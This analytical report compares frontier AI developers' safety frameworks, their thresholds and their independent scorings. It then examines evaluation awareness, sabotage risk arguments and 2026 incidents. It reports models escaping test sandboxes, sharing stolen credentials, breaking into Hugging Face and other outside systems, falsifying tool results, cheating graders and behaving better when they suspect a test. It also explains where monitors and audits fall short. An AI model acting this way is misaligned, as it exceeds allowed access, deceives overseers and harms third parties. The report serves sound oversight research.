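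The choice of 2+ for cyberattacks is debatable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want to steal a model with this ability, yet it designed 2+ to keep out insiders and non-state groups. It argues that society could adapt to a theft, partly by automating its defences, so stricter security would hold back innovation too much. The levels are also only recommendations, and the company may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers give to similar models.

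Suppose Google is preparing to release a new Gemini model. Staff first run early warning evaluations, which test for the abilities in the table. Each Critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it as a buffer. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the Critical level and draw up a response plan. They may also move the alert threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from the Critical level.

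If the model has reached a Tracked or Critical level, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical level, they must also write a safety case, which argues, in a form others can assess, that the safeguards have made the severe risk acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the assessment, including any safety case. For the levels on stealth and AI research, Google also needs this approval for high-risk uses inside the company, such as having the model build its security systems.

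Training does not need this approval, so Google can keep developing a model without a safety case after it reaches a Critical level, as long as Google considers the model's security adequate. This leaves a gap if a model is dangerous before release, though the rule for high-risk internal use partly closes it.

Like OpenAI, Google may take rivals' releases into account, in Google's case when it judges the residual risk of misuse. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, another release may add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if two companies apply it to each other, both could end up with weak safeguards.

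A reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, called the changes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* a meaningful improvement. The reviewer welcomed the earlier tier and the tighter security, but found the stealth threshold vague and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer also objected that the two levels for weapons of mass destruction differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google DeepMind does not explain.

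The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is three sentences long. The company writes that it has allocated responsibilities and set procedures for escalating problems, but the reviewer points out that it does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. This would be easy to fix, because a company can name a decision-maker without solving any scientific problem, and Meta has named one.

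### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta starts with eight catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent: three involving cyberattacks, three involving biological or chemical weapons, and two involving loss of control. For each one, it describes threat scenarios that could lead to that outcome, then the abilities a model would need, then tests for those abilities. One outcome is mass casualties or heavy financial loss from AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software. In the matching scenario, the AI finds flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and does so at much lower cost.

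Meta argues that outcomes are a more durable basis for a framework than abilities, which change with every model. The argument has some merit, since a list of disasters should need less revision than a list of tests. But Meta still has to measure abilities to tell whether a model could contribute to a disaster, so it has the same testing problems as other developers.

Meta's approach to loss of control is more distinctive. It tracks two failures that would make many catastrophes possible, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that an uncontrolled AI might cause. The first failure is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release, for instance because the model behaves differently in tests. The second is losing the ability to monitor a model while it runs.

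Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the threat scenarios. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned setting. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, relied mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. That test is harder to meet, so more models should now qualify for the higher ratings.

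However, Meta has made the consequences of a High or Critical rating milder. According to its change log, the instruction for a High model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's promise to protect model weights is also weaker for Critical models than for High models, though Critical models are more dangerous. It promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and attaches no such condition to a High model.

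Meta's framework is easier to examine because Meta publishes some figures. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. A model that solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category provisionally counts as High, and Meta will not release it in that setting until harder tests are complete. This threshold is sensitive enough to flag a model that fails most of its tries. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of about 13% per try would be enough, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is roughly 0.75.

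The example for biology is much more lenient. To be acceptable for release, a model above the moderate level should refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a test on dangerous biology, and to at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them, but it also asks for evidence of "reliable refusal", and a model that responds safely to only 40% of jailbreak attempts is not reliable by any ordinary standard.

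Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Meta's threat modelling but criticised its handling of biological and chemical risks, where Meta has not disclosed the scores at which a model would count as dangerous. They also objected that Meta's board has no stated power over releases.

### xAI's numerical thresholds

xAI went further than the others in tying release to test scores, and then removed the scores. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for release. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

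With numbers like these, anyone who sees the results can tell whether the model passed, but it is hard to know whether passing means the model is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which assessed an earlier version from August 2025, objected that xAI had not connected its numbers to any particular threat scenario or to specific safeguards.

xAI's 5% limit could be far too loose or perfectly adequate, depending on how many answers an attacker needs, which xAI did not specify. Suppose that a model answers exactly 5% of restricted questions, each independently of the others. An attacker who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), but practically no chance of getting all 20.

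The honesty condition is weak however it is interpreted, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would meet it. Meta uses the same test and gives a score of at least 40% as an example of what it would accept. If that score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, Meta's condition is even looser, because a model could lie in 60% of cases and still meet it.

xAI dropped both numbers in its June 2026 framework. It also dropped the list of public tests it had named, and now writes that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". The company promises to weigh the probability and severity of harm against risk tiers with a safety margin, but it publishes neither the tiers nor the margin. Since a poor threshold is easier to criticise and improve than an undisclosed one, this was a step backwards.

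Other changes improved xAI's framework. In December, xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests as its safeguard against cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June, it acknowledged that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help and described filters and monitoring as well as refusals. It also added manipulation to its list of risks and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It still does not name the person who decides on a release.

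### Companies that published late or not at all

xAI had only a draft ready at the time of the French summit in February 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) applied to future systems "not currently in development", so it covered neither the Grok models already on sale nor the ones in training. The company promised an updated version within three months. The version that followed is dated 20 August, more than six months later.

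In March 2025, METR listed six companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had published no framework: Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Some of the six had made the commitments after the summit. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none either.

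The Future of Life Institute records that the Chinese companies in its index have signed Chinese industry commitments, which include a pledge to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". One of its reviewers dismissed general pledges of this kind as "generic and used only as a reference". The Institute also briefed its reviewers on Chinese law, because Chinese companies work under a regulatory system that relies less on voluntary public documents. A company without a framework may still have safeguards, and the Institute credits Z.ai with some measures against threats from models used inside the company. But outsiders have no stated thresholds or promises to check these companies' actions against.

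### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of completeness comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with supporting quotations and suggestions.

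Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51%.

| Dimension | What a complete framework would contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways of finding known and unknown risks, and of modelling how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
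| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable indicators of danger and of control | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and evidence that they work, with continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Named decision-makers, independent checks and openness to outsiders | 20% | 75% |

Nearly all the companies shared some gaps. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, since they test for a fixed list of dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" where they should have given a probability or a measurable condition. Plans for controlling a model that resists control were also thin, and mostly described research the companies hoped to carry out.

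Independent oversight was just as rare. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many promises contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as a pause. The companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards when needed, without specifying them in advance. Microsoft, for example, expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) significantly and outlines processes for adding better tests as they mature. This approach is sensible while the science is changing, but it leaves outsiders with little to check today.

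The standards of aviation and nuclear power may not suit AI. Those industries developed their rules over decades, largely by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. xAI made a similar point in December 2025 when it contrasted AI with aerospace engineering. A developer cannot foresee everything the public will do with a general-purpose model, and most use is private, so outsiders are less able to spot and report new kinds of abuse.

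The objection is strongest for risk analysis. Even the imaginary company with the best of everyone's commitments scored only 28% on it, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to set and measure a tolerable level of risk from AI. The objection is much weaker for governance. Appointing a risk officer, or having auditors check whether staff followed the policy, requires no breakthrough, and the imaginary company's score of 75% shows that companies have between them already made most of these commitments. Stelling and colleagues add that some AI disasters could be irreversible, in which case developers cannot rely on learning from accidents as older industries did.

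The percentages deserve some caution. The study measured the companies against an ideal from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Other experts might choose different criteria or weights. The study also predates the 2026 revisions, so its individual scores are out of date, although several of its criticisms still apply to the newer texts.

The Future of Life Institute's index from summer 2026 is more recent but less fine-grained. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic received a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but received a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

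Much like SaferAI, the panel complained of few measurable thresholds, little independent oversight and unclear authority to decide. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reviews would provide, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence. The panel did assign its own grades, and it emphasized more than SaferAI did the clauses that let a company relax its rules when competitors are less careful. Reviewers found such clauses across the leading developers' frameworks and warned that they encourage a race to the bottom.

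SaferAI's scores and the Institute's framework grades cover documents rather than conduct. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never describes. Stelling and colleagues mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Other parts of the Institute's index do consider conduct, such as the tests companies have run and the harms linked to their products, but the Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report about themselves. The documents can also be out of date by the time anyone grades them. The panel gave xAI its D for the August 2025 version, which the company had already replaced in December. It replaced the December version a few weeks after the grading began.

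## Why is it harder to rule out danger as models become more autonomous?

The early frameworks relied on a simple argument that a model lacked the ability to cause the harm if it failed tasks that a dangerous model could do. Nobody therefore had to know how the model would use that ability, and the safeguards did not have to be effective.

Once a model passes tests for a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. A developer that still wants to release the model can argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model will not try to cause it. For biological weapons, the developer has to rely mostly on safeguards, because some users will ask for help however the model tends to behave. An agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks on its own, could do harm that no user asked for, so the developer also needs evidence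 about the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave.

Propensities and safeguards are harder to measure than abilities. A model that can solve a problem will usually do so within a few dozen tries if testers prompt it well, but a tendency to misbehave might appear only once in 100,000 tasks, or only in a situation that no tester imagined. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model disposed to sabotage also has a clearer reason to hide that disposition than a model skilled at virology has to hide its skill.

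### How Anthropic's tests stopped giving clear answers

Anthropic ran into this problem with automated AI research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund recount that the company's policy once had a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to set out the main misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, and again with Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed this threshold. Doing so now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

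Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer show it was below the threshold. In one test, with a new scaffold, it sped up a piece of low-level code 427-fold, past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic treats as equal to 40 hours of expert work. The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

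Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". In the survey, staff who used the model every day reported that it could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and struggled to change course when it learned something new. These reports are informative, but the survey is weak evidence for a safety decision. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and added that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions "has broken down".

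### What a clean record can prove

Testers could watch what an agent does instead of asking what it can do. If they give it many chances to misbehave and it never takes one, how much does this prove?

Let *p* be the chance that the agent misbehaves in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run that clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

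(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Now suppose that each trial is one action and that the agent goes on to take a million actions. A large company running a thousand copies of a coding agent could reach that number in a day if each copy took a thousand actions.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million actions |
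|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The numbers on the right are upper limits rather than forecasts, and the true rate may be zero. But even a respectable test of a thousand clean trials cannot rule out 3,000 failures in a million actions. The bottom row still allows for substantial risk. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions would be 63%. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, testers would need about 58 million clean trials.

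Ability tests need far fewer tries. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries.

Most failures do little damage. Opus 4.6, for example, occasionally sent an email without permission to get a task done. A catastrophe requires a serious failure that nobody stops in time, so safeguards can make up for some of the uncertainty. If monitoring caught 99% of failures, only 30 of 3,000 would get through. But the developer would have to prove that rate, and by the same rule, showing that the monitor misses no more than 1% would take catching all of 300 planted failures.

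The calculation also overstates what the tests show, because it treats them as independent trials. A thousand variations on ten scenarios provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials would. Finding no failures in the tests supports the bound only if the agent behaves the same way in real use.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the models' safety.

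In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and is unpredictable otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completed 1,000 trials without a failure but suspected a test in 900 of them. Only the other 100 would be evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3/1,000 (0.3%) to 3/100 (3%). Over a million actions in which the model didn't suspect a test, that bound would allow 30,000 failures instead of 3,000.

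This is probably too pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. It may also consider this just as often during real work, in which case the trials are still a fair sample. Developers need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and there is less evidence about that.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task, but an effect of that size would make a clean test record close to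 worthless as evidence of safety. Similarly, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described a model that did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test.

Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices, but has published less about how those choices change. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it treated an audit scenario as a test and let that shape a real choice. They found this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 includes little about whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the audit results.

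Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said it was aware of one in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Developers have some ways to counter a model's ability to recognize tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress signs that it thought it was in a test, and ran most of its important evaluations both with and without this change. It also based some scenarios on its employees' real work and studied how the model behaved in early use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internal workings. Without it, they may soon be unable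 to check a company's claims about loss of control.

Models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. After a security incident during AISI's own testing, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight, since a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test.

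### Arguing the case

The main response to these difficulties is for the developer to argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as Google DeepMind does in its safety cases, instead of seeking a pass or a fail. Others can then look for flaws. The argument can combine what the model can do, how it behaves, how the developer trained it and what would happen if it misbehaved, so no single test has to be decisive.

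Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by its own models before its rules required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted that the company's policy had so far applied in practice mainly to human misuse, and they wrote about the models' own misaligned actions as practice. Anthropic then committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it no longer had to rely only on its increasingly doubtful judgements about the research threshold.

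Two weeks after the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which bases the whole framework on arguments about risk. Anthropic had decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The company now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe will not become much more likely, and admits that they may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

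The policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each one covers all the company's public models, and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It has to include:

- the threat models that Anthropic considered
- test results and other evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains for each threat and overall
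- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why
- notable changes since the last report, including safeguards that Anthropic did not apply as described.

A system card contains much of the same evidence as a risk report, but the risk report also includes a conclusion about the overall danger and the reasons for going ahead despite it.

### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

In the February sabotage report, Anthropic considers an AI model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses that access to make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might distort the results of safety research so that the organisation trusts a safeguard that does not work. The report does not cover harm that people cause deliberately with the model's help. Anthropic relies on four claims to conclude that the risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible".

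| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use, and researchers found it hard to create such a model on purpose | The argument works only if each model closely resembles the one before |
| Anthropic found no such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use, and outside testing | Testers cannot try every situation |
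| Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from the testers | It makes careless mistakes and is poor at completing secret tasks unnoticed | It may recognise tests |
| Opus 4.6 is too limited to carry out a complex harmful plan without detection | It reasons poorly unless it writes its reasoning down, and staff doubt that it can manage long projects | Each new model is more capable |

The testers found that Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed, and that it was aggressive about acquiring login credentials during internal trials. Anthropic attributes these lapses to overeagerness to finish the assigned task, and notes that the model did not appear to hide any of them from a monitor that could read its reasoning. That explanation fits the examples, but Anthropic accepts that its case is weaker against a model that turns dangerous only in rare circumstances, and it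 assumes that Opus 4.6 may have some undiscovered problems of this kind.

The weakest part of the argument that a model is safe is the claim that it could not have fooled its testers. Anthropic calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. In one of its two tests of the ability to deceive, the model had to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one, and it succeeded 18% of the time with a monitor reading its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. This is reasonable if the model has to succeed repeatedly, since the chance of three successes in a row at that rate is about 0.6%, but a plan that needed only one success would have an 18% chance of working.

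The second test was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that it would pass every test and still cause a failure in wide use. The rule of three shows why testing can miss such rare failures. Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability on this task and had no confidence in the result, so it had no useful measurement of the strategy that a patient, deceptive model would be most likely to choose.

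Anthropic also tested its auditors by giving them models that it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor identified 7 of 10 planted quirks with no human help. One of the three it missed was a form of research sandbagging that could pass for ordinary incompetence. In later exercises, the auditors caught every misaligned model. But all these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its most capable models.

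If the auditors missed something, monitoring would have to catch it. An older Claude model automatically checked at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Checking a sample works much better against a saboteur who acts repeatedly than against one who acts once. If the model checked exactly 10% of prompts at random, it would have a 10% chance of checking a single harmful act, but about a 90% chance of checking at least one of 22 separate acts. Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end, and they did not cover every internal use.

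Anthropic then applies the argument to eight routes to disaster, and rates how strongly good behaviour and monitoring protect against each. Protection is weakest against a rogue deployment, in which a model keeps running inside the company beyond its developers' control. Anthropic rates the model's lack of any inclination to do this as a moderate protection and monitoring as a weak one, and lists no other significant protection. It is reassured mainly by the plan's high complexity, which would probably make it too hard for Opus 4.6.

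The argument therefore still depends heavily on what the model cannot do. Anthropic trusts its audits partly because the model is too unreliable to deceive them. It also trusts its modest safeguards, in part because the model is too limited to get past them. Better models will weaken both parts of the argument. It was a good argument for February 2026, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could not simply reuse it for the next model.

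Monitoring may also become less effective over time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch AI agents misbehaving. They found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had eight main claims about misalignment, up from four. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic listed that models might be better at acting covertly than it believed, and might more often be aware that they were being evaluated.

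### Is an argument easier to bend than a threshold?

A company that has to argue its model is safe can convince itself too easily. Outsiders can see whether a company broke a rule against releasing any model that scores above 50 on a test. A requirement for a strong argument is harder to check, because the people who want to release the model write the argument and decide whether it is strong. A risk described as "very low but not negligible" has no number attached, so later events could not easily prove the description wrong. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

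Some of the evidence supports the objection. METR judged that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Under version 3.0 of the policy, such a verdict is not binding, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Fixed thresholds also leave room for judgement, though. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Opus 4.6 beat the numerical mark on the code-speed test, but Anthropic still decided, mainly by asking 16 employees, that the model had not crossed the threshold fixed in writing. The decision may have been correct, but it still depended on the company's judgement, and outsiders had less of the reasoning to examine.

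A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to attack. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but disputed one step in the argument, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Written arguments can also lead developers to disclose bad news. The August report raised the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

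On balance, the reply is a good answer to the claim that the old thresholds were firmer, at least for autonomy, where no available test could settle the question. But firm commitments are still needed. Anthropic writes that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts "could" lead it to withdraw or modify a model. It could instead state in advance how many attempts would lead it to act, and which other findings would defeat its argument. That would keep the flexibility of an argued case while making bad results harder to explain away.

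### From one agent to a team

Most of this evidence concerns one model at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in groups. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic considered whether copies of the model might conspire. It argued that the copies would have to communicate in plain text, where a person or a monitor would probably notice a complex plan.

Agents could also fail as a group without conspiring, if each one leaves problems for another to catch. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one agent working alone misses 10% of dangerous errors. Two agents that check independently should together miss only 1%. But if each checks less carefully because the other is there, and misses 40%, then together they will miss 16%, which is more than the single agent missed. A developer therefore cannot work out a team's safety from tests of each agent alone.

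If the way a team divides its work can affect how safely it acts, a developer has to test each arrangement it plans to use and test again when it changes one.

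## What must a framework cover before a model is released?

A rule that applied only at public release suited early chatbots, which could do little harm until the public could talk to them. An agent that runs code and uses networks can do damage wherever it runs, and its developer runs it many times before release, during training, in tests and in the everyday work of its staff.

In some ways the risk is higher before release than after. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Testers also switch off some safeguards during elicitation. Training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one, so even a very rare failure is likely to happen eventually. Researchers may also run far more agents at once than a customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 to work on the Navier–Stokes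 problem in mathematics.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They had to solve its tasks inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Some models looked for the answers online, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

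The trouble had started in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not access. It left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board where agents shared stolen credentials and ways of attacking systems.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
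|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got round the limits on internet access during training | A team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and resumed cybersecurity tests |
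| 8–13 July | Reached the internet through a new flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later confirmed that its models had also broken into four accounts on four publicly available services.

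GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so even the strictest release rule would not have applied to it.

### What OpenAI concluded about the models

OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its August technical report, OpenAI called the conduct "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". OpenAI blames an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

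The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of the explanation.

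The incident is hard to dismiss as an outlier because training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run behind the main model, attempts to probe systems outside the task also increased. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent in that run, but serious ones became much more common. The exact combination of behaviours in the incident may have been rare, but training was making several of them more common. In November, California sued OpenAI over what it said were at least 80 escapes from testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

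The models also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, for instance by erasing or altering their records. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on, and there was little sign that the models tried to fool human reviewers. The deception was easy to find afterwards because the models wrote openly about it in their reasoning. Developers cannot count on later models doing the same, since Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening.

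### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The test also lacked several other protections that customers' agents have, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly when its own staff used them for coding.

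OpenAI later tested what these safeguards would have done. The standard instructions and software for its products could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The monitoring system OpenAI has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

These results probably make the safeguards look more effective than they are, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. The results also hold only if somebody would have acted on a warning. In June, an alert went off and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI needed a rule about when to stop a test as well as more alerts.

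OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the research model because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Any developer that matches its safeguards to a model's known abilities can make the same mistake. A developer tests a model to find out what it can do, so it has to choose the safeguards for the test before it knows. It is safer to assume that the model may be much more capable than expected.

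### Similar incidents at other developers

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judges the conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it finds no attempt at concealment.

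Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

The safeguard missing from Anthropic's tests was isolation. Telling a model that nothing around it is real does not replace isolation, and may make an accident worse by giving the model a reason to be less careful. The AISI investigators saw something similar when Mythos 5 wrongly decided that the people it was attacking were simulated.

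### What the frameworks already required

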